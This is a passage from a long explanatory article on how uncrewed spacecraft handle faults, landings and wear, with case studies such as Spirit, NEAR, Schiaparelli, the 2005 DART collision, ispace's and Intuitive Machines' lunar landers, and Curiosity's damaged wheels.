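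The team began trying to drive Spirit out in November 2009, and a second wheel soon failed. In January 2010 NASA stopped trying to free the rover and announced that it would work as a stationary station. Spirit stopped communicating that March as winter reduced its power. The team had understood much of why the rover was stuck, including the crust, which the software could not have inferred from the shape of the ground. But with only four of its six wheels working, the rover could not carry out the manoeuvres needed to get free.

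People also learn from a bad drive and change later routes, whereas fault protection only stops the drive. In 2014 Curiosity slipped far more than expected among the large sand ripples of Hidden Valley, though it had crossed other ripples before. Its drivers took it back out within a few sols and decided to avoid large ripple fields from then on (Lamarre and Kelly, 2024, *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility*). They had been choosing soft ground because sharp rocks were damaging the wheels, so they had to weigh wheel damage against slipping.

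### When the response makes things worse

A monitor can also raise a false alarm, and the response then disturbs a healthy spacecraft. NASA nearly lost its Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous (NEAR) mission this way. On 20 December 1998 the spacecraft fired its main engine to catch up with the asteroid Eros. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999) describes what a review board learned about the next 27 hours.

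When the engine started, it jolted the craft sideways, probably at more than 0.15 metres per second squared. The threshold was 0.10, so the software shut the engine down within a fraction of a second. The jolt was normal, and the engine had produced one on its only earlier firing, in July 1997, but nobody had realised what it meant for the threshold. The board concluded that the software should have ignored the sensor during start-up, or at least used a higher threshold or more averaging.

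Engineers had prepared a script of commands for an aborted burn, but one command was missing. The spacecraft began to turn with its thrusters instead of the spinning reaction wheels it normally used for steering, and went into a series of uncontrolled movements. Its signal disappeared 37 seconds after ignition. Signals took almost 21 minutes to reach Earth, so the trouble was well under way before anyone could see it.

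NEAR fired its thrusters thousands of times and used 29 kilograms of fuel. Its panels lost sunlight, the voltage dropped, and the software switched off the data recorder, which erased most of the evidence. Eventually the craft steadied itself in its lowest safe mode, with its panels facing the Sun. The board credits the fault protection with keeping the battery from draining completely, but writes that its actions "possibly even exacerbated" the long recovery.

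The team found the cause of the abort within two days and made a successful burn on 3 January 1999. NEAR reached Eros in February 2000, 13 months late and with hardly any fuel to spare. With the evidence gone, even human investigators never fully explained the 27 hours. The board ran more than 128 simulations on copies of all six flight processors, and in these the fault protection quickly brought the spacecraft under control. The board also found software errors that could have prolonged the trouble, but these could not account for all of it.

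Mars Global Surveyor's own fault response destroyed it in November 2006, after nine years in orbit around Mars. A faulty command update led the spacecraft to report a stuck solar panel, enter safe mode and turn to an angle at which the Sun shone directly on one of its two batteries. The battery overheated. The software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging it, and both batteries were flat within about 12 hours. Each automatic response was reasonable for the fault its designers had in mind. A person looking at the battery temperature and the spacecraft's orientation together would probably have suspected the Sun, but the antenna was pointing the wrong way and no data reached Earth.

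On 7 May 1994, after the small American probe Clementine had mapped the Moon for two months, its computer froze with thrusters open. They fired until the probe's attitude-control fuel was gone, which left it spinning about 80 times a minute and ended its planned visit to an asteroid. The software limited how long the thrusters could fire, but it ran on the computer that had frozen. The processor also had a watchdog timer, a separate circuit that restarts a computer when it stops responding, but the hurried project had not written the software to use it. Clementine had too little independent protection, whereas the protection on NEAR and Mars Global Surveyor acted on a wrong reading of the situation. Spirit's battery circuit worked in 2004 because it did not depend on the failing computer.

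### Foreseen and unforeseen causes

Fault detection is largely automated, with exceptions such as Purgatory, but people diagnose the causes that nobody foresaw. Distance does not explain this division of labour. Even the International Space Station, a few hundred kilometres up with a crew aboard, sends all its sensor data to the ground, where people and computers do nearly all the analysis, according to Badger and colleagues.

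Some automatic recoveries have worked without a diagnosis. NEAR steadied itself without any contact with Earth, and Spirit's battery circuit saved what charge was left. Facing the Sun or disconnecting a battery helps with many different faults, just as safe mode does. The same is true of the repeated calculations that Perseverance uses to get round its faulty memory.

Other recoveries work because people have diagnosed the fault beforehand. When the European Space Agency lowered the orbit of its radar satellite Sentinel-1B at the end of its life, uneven thrust could push the satellite into safe mode during a burn. Engineers added a response that stopped the burn before that happened, which reduced the time lost. Software handles more faults by itself as such rules build up over a mission, but someone has to find out what went wrong before each rule can be written.

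The strongest counterexamples are programs that do diagnose faults, such as Remote Agent on Deep Space 1. A 2025 summary from JPL calls the current design of fault protection "not sustainable" as engineers ask for more autonomy, and describes a trial of similar software called MONSID. MONSID uses a mathematical model of how each component should behave. When the sensor readings contradict the model, it drops the assumptions about one component at a time. If the contradiction disappears when it leaves out a particular valve, for example, that valve is probably faulty.

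This goes well beyond a fixed threshold because engineers don't have to list every combination of symptoms in advance. It could plausibly have cast doubt on the overcharging explanation on Mars Global Surveyor, if its model had included sunlight on the battery. The trial so far uses a simulated spacecraft with faults that engineers insert, which is easier because they know what the answer should be. Spirit's fault was in the file system and its settings, and the hardware was working as designed, so a program that models only hardware and motion would have found no faulty component.

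## Landing and docking without human intervention

A lander can't use safe mode on its way down, because it falls if its engines stop while the computer waits for instructions. A Mars landing is also too short for controllers on Earth to help. Schiaparelli, a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent there in 2016, was due to touch down 5 minutes and 43 seconds after it detected the atmosphere. Even when Mars is closest to Earth, a signal takes about six minutes to get there and back.

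A signal travels to the Moon and back in less than three seconds, so people on Earth could in principle intervene in a landing. But a lander burns fuel if it hovers while they decide, and the last part of the descent is too fast for them to control. Docking allows more time, since two spacecraft in the same orbit can usually hold their distance for minutes or hours. Two Soviet spacecraft docked automatically in 1967, and Russia's Progress cargo ships have done so routinely for decades.

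### The landing loop

During a descent, the lander repeats four steps many times a second:

1. It reads its sensors. Gyroscopes measure rotation, accelerometers measure changes in speed, and a radar or laser altimeter measures the distance to the ground.
2. It updates its state estimate, the system's own best calculation of its position, speed, attitude (which way it is pointing) and health.
3. Guidance software works out what thrust would take it from there to a gentle touchdown.
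4. The engines fire, and the motion of the lander changes what the sensors read next.

Most of the failures in this section began in the second step. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure only changes, so the computer has to add the changes up, and small errors add up with them. The altimeter corrects the result, but it has errors of its own. Software commonly blends the two:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

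Suppose the software predicts a height of 1,000 metres and the altimeter reads 1,040. With a gain of 0.25, the software moves its estimate a quarter of the way towards the reading, to 1,010 metres. A high gain makes the estimate fluctuate with noisy readings, while a low gain lets old errors persist. Designers also have to decide what the software does when the prediction and the reading are very far apart. It can reject the measurement, discard its own estimate or keep using both, and three spacecraft failed because their software did one of these at the wrong time.

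### Matching pictures to a map

An altimeter measures a lander's height but not its position on the map. When Perseverance hung from its parachute on 18 February 2021, its estimated position could have been wrong by about 3 kilometres. Jezero crater has cliffs, boulder fields and sand, and an error of that size could have put the rover on any of them.

Perseverance solved this with terrain-relative navigation, which finds a craft's position by matching pictures of the ground to a stored map. The rover carried a map that people had made from orbital pictures, and a second map that marked the hazards. After the heat shield dropped away, a camera began photographing the ground from a height of about 4 kilometres, and in about ten seconds the computer worked out the rover's position to within about 40 metres. It corrected each picture for the rover's height and tilt to look like the view from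 overhead, then matched a few large patches to the map to remove most of the error, and many small ones to refine the position.

The computer then picked the safest place it could still reach, released the parachute and flew there on rockets. The rover touched down about 5 metres from the chosen point. Months earlier, people had done the slow work of judging which ground was safe. The software had to determine the spacecraft's position and choose among the places they had graded.

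Swati Mohan, who led the landing's guidance and control operations, had estimated the chance of landing safely at Jezero as about 85% without the system and 99% with it. Both figures come from simulations, and one safe landing isn't enough to tell which is more accurate. But the accuracy of the touchdown is strong evidence that the matching worked.

### How DART hit its target in 2005

NASA launched DART, the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, on 15 April 2005 to approach an old communications satellite called MUBLCOM and manoeuvre around it. People could have supervised DART in Earth orbit, but its designers gave it no way to receive commands because they wanted to show that it could operate without human help. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains how it ran into the satellite less than 11 hours after launch.

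The trouble began with DART's GPS receiver, whose speed measurement was off by about 0.6 metres per second. When the estimated and measured positions drifted too far apart, the software discarded its estimate and restarted from the receiver's figures, including the wrong speed. The estimate then drifted again, and the software reset itself about every three minutes for the rest of the mission. An uncorrected error of 0.6 metres per second adds up to 108 metres in three minutes.

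The receiver's error should have been harmless because the specification allowed for errors of up to 2 metres per second, but the software couldn't cope with errors that large. The gain was also too low, so the software relied too heavily on its own predictions. The team had lowered the gain late in development, after correcting a missing unit conversion in a simulation, and had skipped proper tests of the change to keep the launch date. Investigators later showed that the original gain would have broken the cycle of resets, and concluded that proper tests would have exposed the problem with the lower one. Simulations before launch had missed the effect of the receiver's error because the simulated receiver measured speed perfectly.

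DART kept firing its thrusters to correct errors that existed only in its estimate, and used far too much fuel. Ground operators could see this happening. The craft was supposed to start measuring its distance to MUBLCOM with a laser-based sensor only after flying through an imaginary sphere 200 metres behind the satellite, with a radius of 6.3 metres. It missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. From then on, the sensor gave DART increasingly precise readings of the satellite's direction but no distance measurements.

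DART's collision-avoidance software came on 83 seconds before impact, but it used the same false estimate of position and speed as the rest of the system. When the two craft touched, DART was closing in at 1.5 metres per second, while its computer calculated that it was 130 metres away and backing off. Both craft survived, and MUBLCOM resumed operating after a reset. DART then retired itself because it had calculated that its fuel was nearly gone, though about 30% was left.

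Scott Croomes, who chaired the investigation, told SpaceNews (2006) that the mishap had no single cause. The board thought that removing any one of the immediate causes would have prevented it. The board's most useful recommendation for later craft was a collision sensor completely independent of the main navigation sensors.

### Two altimeters that were right

Schiaparelli entered the Martian atmosphere on 19 October 2016, and for three minutes almost everything went to plan. Its parachute then opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the craft swung more violently than its designers had expected. The gyroscope unit reached the top of its measurement range and set a flag indicating this.

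According to ESA's *ExoMars 2016* (2017), the report of the inquiry into the crash, the software assumed that Schiaparelli was turning at the maximum rate for as long as the flag stayed up, when it was actually swinging back and forth. The flag stayed up far too long, and by the end the estimated attitude was wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

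The designers had expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds. Preflight simulations had produced swings of about 150 degrees per second, and at that rate an error of 165 degrees takes about 1.1 seconds to build up. In 15 milliseconds, the error would have reached about 2 degrees. The inquiry board concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded with the shorter flag. Nobody had measured how long the flag lasted when the unit was delivered.

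The false attitude did no harm until the radar came on. The radar measures distance along its beam, so the software has to convert this to height:

height = distance × cos(angle between the beam and the vertical)

A beam pointing straight down has an angle of zero, and the cosine of zero is 1. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a correct distance of 3.7 kilometres became a height of about −3.6 kilometres, which is below ground.

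The software detected that the radar and the gyroscopes disagreed. Its designers had expected that only a radar fault could cause this, so the software ignored the radar for five seconds. It then accepted the readings anyway, because landing without radar was impossible. It never checked whether the attitude estimate was wrong, although a lander that was really upside down would not have received radar echoes from the ground.

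Because the calculated height was negative, every condition for the end of the landing was already met. Schiaparelli dropped its parachute and started its engines, which were set to stop when the sum of the lander's kinetic and potential energy fell below a limit. Per kilogram, a height of −3.6 kilometres contributes about −13,000 joules, while even a speed of 100 metres per second contributes only 5,000. The total was far below the limit, so the engines stopped after 3 seconds instead of 30. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the impact speed as 540 kilometres an hour.

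The board listed simple checks that could have caught the error. For instance, a lander's altitude can't be negative, and it can't fall from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in a second. A check would also have needed a backup, and the board thought the lander could have used its radar as one, to work out its tilt.

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander in nearly the opposite way. On its approach in April 2023, the lander flew over the rim of a crater and the ground dropped away by about 3 kilometres. Mehta notes in *Moon Monday #129* that the laser rangefinder correctly measured the jump in height. But ispace (2023) found that the software filtered out readings that differed greatly from its own estimate, to protect the lander from a broken sensor. The software classed the rangefinder as broken and ignored it from then on.

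The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, upright and apparently in good order. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface. At that speed it would have needed well over an hour to come down, and it ran out of fuel first. An object falling 5 kilometres on the Moon hits the ground after about 79 seconds at roughly 127 metres per second.

The company had moved the landing site after its main design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not properly include the terrain on the new route. The filter may have been sensible for the old route.

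### Late, missing and noisy readings

ispace's second lander also crashed, in June 2025, but for a different reason. ispace (2025) blamed the rangefinder hardware, which produced valid readings too late, and found no fault with the guidance software. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #228*, reports that the readings became correct only when the lander was about a kilometre above the surface, and that ispace had switched to another rangefinder because the supplier had discontinued the old model.

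Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports that the lander's last data showed it at a height of 193 metres, moving at 42 metres per second. If it was moving straight down, it had less than five seconds left. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of about 4.6 metres per second squared (the square of the speed divided by twice the height). The engine would also have had to cancel lunar gravity, another 1.6 metres per second squared, which brings the total to nearly four times the thrust needed to hover.

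ispace cleared its own software, which warrants some scepticism, but it also brought in outside experts. ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026) describes a review that covered the system around the rangefinder as well as the rangefinder itself. The experts recommended terrain-relative navigation, more testing, more careful choice of suppliers and better fault detection. So the software may have worked as its designers intended, but the design left the lander dependent on one kind of height reading.

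Odysseus, built by Intuitive Machines of Houston, had no working altimeter when it landed in February 2024. Nobody had released a safety lock on its rangefinders before launch. Engineers discovered this once the craft was in lunar orbit and hurriedly changed the software to use an experimental NASA laser instrument on board, but the computer never used its readings during the descent. Odysseus landed using its cameras and motion sensors. It was still moving sideways when it touched the ground, CBS News reports, and it broke a leg and tipped over. It still worked for about a week, and became the first private craft to make a soft landing on the Moon.

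The company's next lander, Athena, ended up on its side near the Moon's south pole on 6 March 2025. Spaceflight Now's *Intuitive Machines’ CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown* (2025) gives the three causes that Steve Altemus, the chief executive, described to investors: the laser altimeters gave noisy readings, the low Sun cast long shadows, and the software had trouble recognising craters. The software's reference pictures, taken by a satellite 100 kilometres up, did not show how the craters would look from lower down in that light.

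Athena ran into a limit of the method that had worked so well for Perseverance. It works only if the ground looks like the map, and a crater near the lunar poles can look completely different as the shadows move. According to SpaceQ's *Intuitive Machines IM-2 lands on the Moon*, the company says that Athena landed in a crater 250 metres from its target. Scientific American's *Athena Lunar Lander Declared Dead on the Moon* gives NASA's figure of about 400 metres. Altemus said that later landers would have more altimeters of different types, a speed sensor that doesn't need light, and a larger database of craters.

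### Do the failures share a pattern?

In three of the six cases, the software relied on a false state estimate when better information was available. DART had a sensor that could have measured the distance to the satellite, but it never switched that function on. Schiaparelli and the first ispace lander both had working altimeters.

Schiaparelli and ispace's lander both crashed even though their altimeters were right. When the altimeter disagreed with the software's estimate, Schiaparelli's software accepted the reading and ispace's rejected it. The designers of both landers had planned for a faulty altimeter but had not considered that the estimate might be wrong. Software can detect a conflict between two sources, but it needs something else to determine which is right, such as another sensor, a map, or the fact that a lander cannot fly below ground.

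The other three cases fit poorly. The second ispace lander got its readings too late, Odysseus had no altimeter readings to trust or reject, and Athena's were too noisy. A pattern broad enough to cover all six, such as that each craft lacked an accurate estimate of its height or distance, would do little more than describe a bad landing.

Some landers have also failed for reasons largely unrelated to the state estimate. India's Vikram crashed in 2019 after its engines produced more thrust than expected and its software limited how fast it could turn to correct its course. Japan's SLIM lost an engine nozzle about 50 metres above the Moon in January 2024 and landed on its nose. Its navigation had worked so well that it still landed about 55 metres from its target.

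### Landings and an impact that worked

Blue Ghost, built by the Texan company Firefly Aerospace, landed upright on 2 March 2025, four days before Athena fell over. It used terrain-relative navigation and moved aside twice during the final descent to avoid hazards. But it landed on a fairly flat lava plain in good light, whereas Athena was trying to land on a mountain near the pole, so the two results are weaker evidence about the companies' software than their close dates suggest.

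India landed Chandrayaan-3 on the Moon in August 2023, four years after its Vikram lander crashed. Engineers had given the new lander more fuel, stronger legs, an extra sensor to measure its speed and a much larger landing area. Most of these changes made the lander more tolerant of mistakes.

NASA reused the name DART for the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, which deliberately crashed a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos on 26 September 2022. Dimorphos is about 160 metres across, and the craft approached at about 6 kilometres per second. Signals took 38 seconds each way, so the craft would have travelled more than 450 kilometres before a correction from Earth could arrive. Its software therefore steered for the last four hours. For most of that time the camera couldn't distinguish Dimorphos from the larger asteroid it orbits, and the software had to switch its target from the larger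 asteroid to Dimorphos about an hour before impact. The craft hit about 25 metres from the centre of Dimorphos and shortened its orbital period by about half an hour.

The impactor steered itself remarkably well, but its task was simpler than docking. It had to keep the asteroid in the middle of the picture and did not have to brake, so the distance hardly mattered. The DART spacecraft of 2005 could also find the direction of its target, but it failed because it lacked information about the distance. Amini and colleagues similarly argue that engineers could trust the steering of Deep Impact, the 2005 comet probe, because they could model the decisions it would have to make.

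### Seven years of lunar landings

The table lists every robotic craft that began a descent to the Moon's surface between January 2019 and December 2025. It excludes craft lost before beginning a descent, such as Russia's Luna-25, which crashed into the Moon in August 2023 after an engine burn in orbit ran too long.

| Date | Lander | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Chang'e-4 | China | Landed upright |
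| April 2019 | Beresheet | SpaceIL (private) | Crashed |
| September 2019 | Vikram (Chandrayaan-2) | India | Crashed |
| December 2020 | Chang'e-5 | China | Landed upright |
| April 2023 | Hakuto-R Mission 1 | ispace (private) | Crashed |
| August 2023 | Chandrayaan-3 | India | Landed upright |
| January 2024 | SLIM | Japan | Landed on its nose, partly worked |
| February 2024 | Odysseus | Intuitive Machines (private) | Tipped over, partly worked |
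| June 2024 | Chang'e-6 | China | Landed upright |
| March 2025 | Blue Ghost | Firefly (private) | Landed upright |
| March 2025 | Athena | Intuitive Machines (private) | Fell on its side, soon shut down |
| June 2025 | Resilience | ispace (private) | Crashed |

Five of the 12 landers landed upright, three landed and toppled, and four crashed. With so few attempts, five successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 72%, assuming every landing had the same chance of ending upright.

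Government landers landed upright in four of six attempts, compared with one of six for private companies. This difference could be luck. If the five upright landings had fallen at random among the 12 craft, government agencies would have got at least four of them about one time in eight. Budgets and experience also differ too much for a fair comparison. NASA's contract for Intuitive Machines' third landing is worth $77.5 million, roughly a thirty-fifth of the cost of Perseverance, although the Perseverance figure covers a whole rover mission. There have been only four attempts to land on Mars since 2016. Schiaparelli crashed, while NASA's InSight and Perseverance and China's Zhurong landed safely.

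More attempts are planned. As of 23 October 2026, Griffin-1, a lander bound for the Moon's south polar region, had passed its environmental tests but had not yet launched (Gohd, 2026, *Private Griffin moon lander gets put to the test*).

### Would a pilot have helped?

Apollo 11 is the best-known argument for having a pilot. On 20 July 1969, the computer was steering the lunar module towards a field of boulders beside a large crater. Neil Armstrong saw the boulders through the window, took over less than 200 metres above the ground, flew past them and landed with less than a minute of fuel left. He controlled the craft's tilt and set its rate of descent, but the computer still adjusted the engine to match.

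Earlier in the descent, the crew had also helped decide whether to trust the landing radar, a problem closer to the failures of Schiaparelli and ispace. The radar's height reading differed from the computer's estimate by about 900 metres. Aldrin read out the difference, Mission Control compared it with its own tracking from Earth, and the crew let the computer use the radar data. On Apollo 14 in 1971, the landing radar initially failed to lock on to the ground. Controllers had the crew switch its circuit breaker off and on, and it began to work a few minutes before landing.

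All six Apollo landing attempts succeeded, and a pilot took over in the final phase of each. Five of NASA's seven uncrewed Surveyor craft also landed successfully on the Moon between 1966 and 1968, though they could not avoid boulders. Blue Ghost and China's recent landers can now do much of what Armstrong did, scanning the ground near the end of the descent and moving to a clearer spot.

People have also caused collisions. On 25 June 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev was steering a Progress cargo ship by remote control towards the Russian space station Mir, where he was on board. The ship normally docked automatically, but this was a test of docking without its expensive radar system. Tsibliyev had no direct reading of distance or speed, only a television picture from the ship's camera, in which Mir was hard to make out against the clouds. His crewmates looked for the ship through the windows with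 a hand-held rangefinder, but by the time they saw it, it was coming in too fast. It hit the station and punctured a module, which the crew had to seal off.

Tsibliyev knew roughly where his target was but not how far away, the same information the first DART lacked. Having a human in control did not make up for the missing information. Armstrong, by contrast, had a good view of the ground, someone reading out his height and speed, and a computer that kept the craft steady.

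A hasty human command can also do damage. Beresheet lost one of its motion sensors during its descent in 2019. SpaceIL preliminarily found that a command from the ground set off a chain of events that shut down the main engine.

Of the failures described above, a pilot could probably have helped most with DART in 2005. Its operators saw the trouble hours before the collision, and an order to back away might have saved the mission, but the spacecraft had no receiver for commands. Nobody on Earth could have helped Schiaparelli, because the landing was over before its first signals arrived. The second ispace lander was a few seconds from the ground when its data stopped.

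The first ispace lander is the most tantalising case because it was slow and stable, and its rangefinder readings contradicted its estimated height. An astronaut looking out of the window would have seen at once that the ground was kilometres away. A controller in Tokyo would have had to notice the contradiction, decide that the rangefinder was right, and have a command ready to make the software use it. The lander would also have needed enough fuel to descend another 5 kilometres, which was more likely just after it crossed the crater rim than at the scheduled landing time.

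## Wear, power and the lack of repair

NASA's InSight lander lost power in December 2022, after four years of recording quakes on Mars, because so much dust had settled on its solar panels that they could no longer charge its batteries. No pilot could have prevented this, but a technician could have brushed the panels clean in minutes.

InSight reached a limit of its hardware, although people often attribute such losses to the limits of autonomy. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a perfect decision-maker, in charge of the same machine at the same moment, could have saved it. The first ispace lander might have survived, because it had a working rangefinder and some fuel left, but InSight would have run out of power anyway. This test works less well for slow damage, because earlier decisions about how to run a machine affect how fast it wears out.

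### Dust on solar panels

InSight's panels produced 5,000 watt-hours per sol at the start of the mission but only 700 by June 2021, SpaceNews reports. By 12 December 2022, they produced about 285, according to NASA's *Mars InSight* (2022). The air also held more dust than usual outside the dust season, which blocked some of the sunlight.

The team had found ways to slow the decline. EarthSky reports that on windy days they had the lander's arm sprinkle dirt from its scoop onto the panels, because the falling grains swept off some of the finer dust. They later saved nearly all the remaining power for the seismometer and ran it for only a few hours per sol. They also switched off the fault protection that would have shut the lander down when power ran low, according to Inverse's *Good night, InSight*. This would be reckless on a healthy spacecraft, but InSight was going to stop working anyway,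 and the team preferred to use its remaining energy to collect data. InSight last made contact on 15 December, and NASA ended the mission six days later.

Opportunity lost its sunlight much faster. A dust storm spread around the planet in June 2018, and the rover sent its last signal on 10 June. The storm lasted about three months, according to Eos. Engineers sent more than a thousand commands before they gave up in February 2019, according to JPL's *NASA's Opportunity Rover Mission on Mars Comes to End*. Nobody could find out whether dust on the panels, batteries damaged by cold or something else kept the rover silent. Better driving would not have helped, because the rover could not have escaped the storm.

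China's Zhurong rover went into hibernation in May 2022 to get through the Martian winter. It was supposed to wake by itself in December, once it was warmer than −15 °C and its panels were generating more than 140 watts, but it never did. Jones (2023) reports in *China's Mars rover may never wake up because of Martian dust* that the mission's chief designer, Zhang Rongqiao, blamed dust. With 30% more dust than expected, the rover would need Mars's strongest sunlight to wake, and with 40% more it could not wake at all. Asia Times gives the 30% as the total build-up on the panels, not the excess over the expected amount. Either way, the wake-up rule probably worked as intended and the panels never generated enough power to trigger it.

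Wind sometimes cleans solar panels on Mars, but mission teams can't count on it. *Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy* (Lamarre and Kelly, 2018) lists these cleanings, along with dust on the panels and in the air, among the main influences on a solar rover's energy. Engineers could fit wipers, but wipers add weight and can jam. NASA avoided the problem on Curiosity and Perseverance by using generators that run on heat from plutonium. Their output falls slowly as the plutonium decays, and Perseverance's generator has at least a decade left, according to Cyprus Mail's *NASA's Perseverance rover is ready to complete a Martian marathon* (2026).

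### Wheels and brakes

Curiosity had driven only about 4 kilometres when its team noticed holes in its aluminium wheels in late 2013. The skin between the treads is 0.75 millimetres thick, the thinnest the manufacturer could machine. *Assessing Mars Curiosity Rover Wheel Damage* (Rankin, Patel and colleagues, 2022) explains that the designers wanted to save weight and reduce the load on the suspension during landing, and had not expected so many pointed rocks embedded in the ground.

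Curiosity's software made the damage to its wheels worse by turning all six at the same speed. A wheel climbing over a rock has farther to travel than one on flat ground, so the other wheels pushed or pulled it against the rock. JPL wrote new software that adjusts each wheel's speed to the ground and began using it routinely in 2017.

The weakness of the wheels also led the drivers to allow the rover less autonomy. For a time they limited drives to ground they could inspect in pictures beforehand, usually less than 30 metres, and they restricted AutoNav for 1,265 sols, about three and a half years. AutoNav looks for obstacles big enough to stop or tip the rover, but the rocks piercing the wheels were often small.

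Even inspecting the wheels is slow without a mechanic on site. The rover has to unfold its arm, photograph the wheels, fold the arm, roll forward about 30 centimetres and repeat the process until it has photographed the whole of every wheel. This takes two hours or more, and people then spend one to two weeks measuring the cracks.

By August 2021 Curiosity had driven 26.3 kilometres and broken four treads, three of them on one wheel. Tests on Earth had led engineers to expect 14 broken treads on a single wheel after 24 kilometres. Rankin and colleagues attribute the lower damage mostly to drivers steering around sharp rocks and partly to the new software, though they say the software's effect is hard to separate from the effect of easier ground.

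Curiosity's wheels have kept getting worse. Pictures from March 2026 show that parts of one wheel's side have collapsed completely, according to PetaPixel's *There's an Even Larger Hole in the Wheel of NASA's Mars Curiosity* (2026). A rover can still drive on very damaged wheels. Engineers estimated in JPL's *Marking 13 Years on Mars, NASA's Curiosity Picks Up New Skills* (2025) that the wheels had years of travel left. If a wheel gets bad enough, Curiosity could tear off the damaged part and drive on the rest.

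Perseverance has much thicker wheel skin, so its team has worried more about motors and brakes. Engineers designed the rover to drive 20 kilometres and tested its motors for 40. When NASA asked for more than another decade of work, JPL tested the same kind of motor for the equivalent of 150 kilometres and approved the rover for 100, which lowered the safety factor from 2 to 1.5.

Engineers discovered that Perseverance was using its wheel brakes much more than they had modelled. Maimone and colleagues explain one cause of wear. The brakes have interlocking teeth, and a motor can shift slightly against them overnight. In the morning the software doesn't have the motor's exact position, so its first pulse of current may twist the motor while the teeth are still engaged, scraping them.

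Since September 2025, the rover has short-circuited each motor while releasing its brake for the first movement after waking. A shorted motor resists turning, so it stays still until the brake's teeth are clear. The team doesn't do this for later movements because a wheel resting on a rock or a steep slope could overcome the resistance and roll. In December 2025, JPL was still testing how long the brakes will last, but it had concluded that nearly all the rover's systems can work until at least 2031.

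### Living past the design life

Despite all this wear, robots on Mars have often lasted far longer than planned:

| Craft | Planned life on Mars | Actual life (to October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Spirit | 90 sols | 6 years |
| Opportunity | 90 sols | 14 years |
| Curiosity | 1 Martian year (687 days) | 14 years, still working |
| InSight | about 2 years | 4 years |
| Perseverance | 1 Martian year | over 5 years, still working |
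| Zhurong | 3 months | 1 year |

Engineers have to be confident that nearly everything on a rover will still work at the end of its planned life, so a healthy rover should last longer than planned. But Opportunity lasted more than 50 times as long as planned, which is far more than an ordinary safety margin would explain.

Opportunity lasted so long partly because its operators kept changing how they ran it. A heater on its arm was stuck on from the start and drained the batteries every night, so the team had the rover disconnect nearly everything overnight. In winter, according to NASA, they drove it from one spot with good sunlight to the next.

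Curiosity's team changed how the rover drills after mechanical trouble, and found another way to take colour panoramas after a filter wheel jammed on one of its cameras. From 2021 they studied whether the rover could safely do several things at once, such as sending data while driving, because its generator was taking longer to recharge the batteries. They also let the rover go to sleep early when it finishes its tasks ahead of schedule. This added autonomy saves energy, which partly makes up for the generator's declining output.

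This kind of care depends on people who know the machine. Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 members left Perseverance's robotic operations team, and because of budget cuts, the project could replace only 40% of them. Nobody has measured how this will affect the rover's lifespan.

### Repairs in orbit

Astronauts repaired the Hubble Space Telescope in orbit. It was launched in April 1990 to an altitude of about 600 kilometres with a main mirror ground to slightly the wrong shape, which blurred its pictures. Astronauts installed corrective optics in December 1993, on the first of five Space Shuttle visits.

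In November 1999 the fourth of Hubble's six gyroscopes failed, leaving two, and the telescope needed three to point accurately. It went into safe mode, which protected it but left it unable to observe. Software could not replace the failed gyroscopes, so a crew went up the next month and replaced all six.

The last visit to Hubble, in May 2009, included a repair the designers had never planned. One of the telescope's spectrographs had not worked since its power supply failed in 2004, and the faulty circuit board was behind a cover held on by 111 small screws. A handrail was in the way, and one of its bolts had a stripped head. Engineers on the ground tried pulling a similar rail loose, then told the astronaut Mike Massimino to do the same. He broke the rail off by hand and replaced the board, and the instrument worked again.

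Repair like this is expensive and dangerous. NASA cancelled the last visit to Hubble after the Columbia disaster of 2003 and looked into sending a robot instead. A panel of the US National Research Council concluded in 2004 that the robot was unlikely to be ready in time, and NASA eventually sent the crew. Nobody has visited since. In June 2024, with Hubble's gyroscopes failing again, NASA switched the telescope to a less efficient mode that needs only one.

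The Galileo probe to Jupiter had a simpler fault, but no one could reach it to make repairs. Its main antenna was supposed to open like an umbrella in 1991, but a few ribs stuck. Someone could probably have loosened them by hand on Earth. The team spent months heating and cooling the antenna and jerking its motors, but could not free the ribs. Galileo had to use a small antenna that sent at most about 160 bits per second instead of 134,000. The team rewrote the software to compress the data and still achieved about 70% of the planned science.

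Badger and colleagues compare two ways to prepare for faults that nobody will be there to fix: building in duplicates of each part, which adds weight, and carrying common spares, which a person or machine has to install. They note that even on the International Space Station, the crew has to respond to leaks and many other emergencies by hand.

### How the odds change over a month

Mean time between failures, or MTBF, is the average running time between one failure and the next. If the risk of failure is the same every day, the chance of running for a time *t* without one is:

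R(t) = exp(−t / MTBF)

Suppose a machine runs day and night and has a fault that stops it once every 20 days on average. Its chance of running for a day without a fault is exp(−1/20), or 95%, where exp means the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. That is good enough with a technician nearby, because if each repair takes two hours, the machine loses about three hours in a 30-day month.

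If the machine is left alone for the same month, the first fault ends the job, and its chance of finishing is exp(−30/20), or 22%. The machine is just as reliable as before, but it now needs 30 days in a row without a fault. To have the same 95% chance over a month as it had over a day, it would need an MTBF 30 times as long, or 600 days. A 95% chance of surviving a Martian year would require an MTBF of about 37 years.

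The more essential parts a machine has, the sooner it is likely to fail. If a machine has ten essential parts and each fails once in 200 days on average, the machine fails once in 20 days on average. Sending two such machines would raise the chance that at least one lasts 30 days from 22% to about 40%. This assumes that the machines fail independently, which two solar-powered rovers in the same dust storm would not do.

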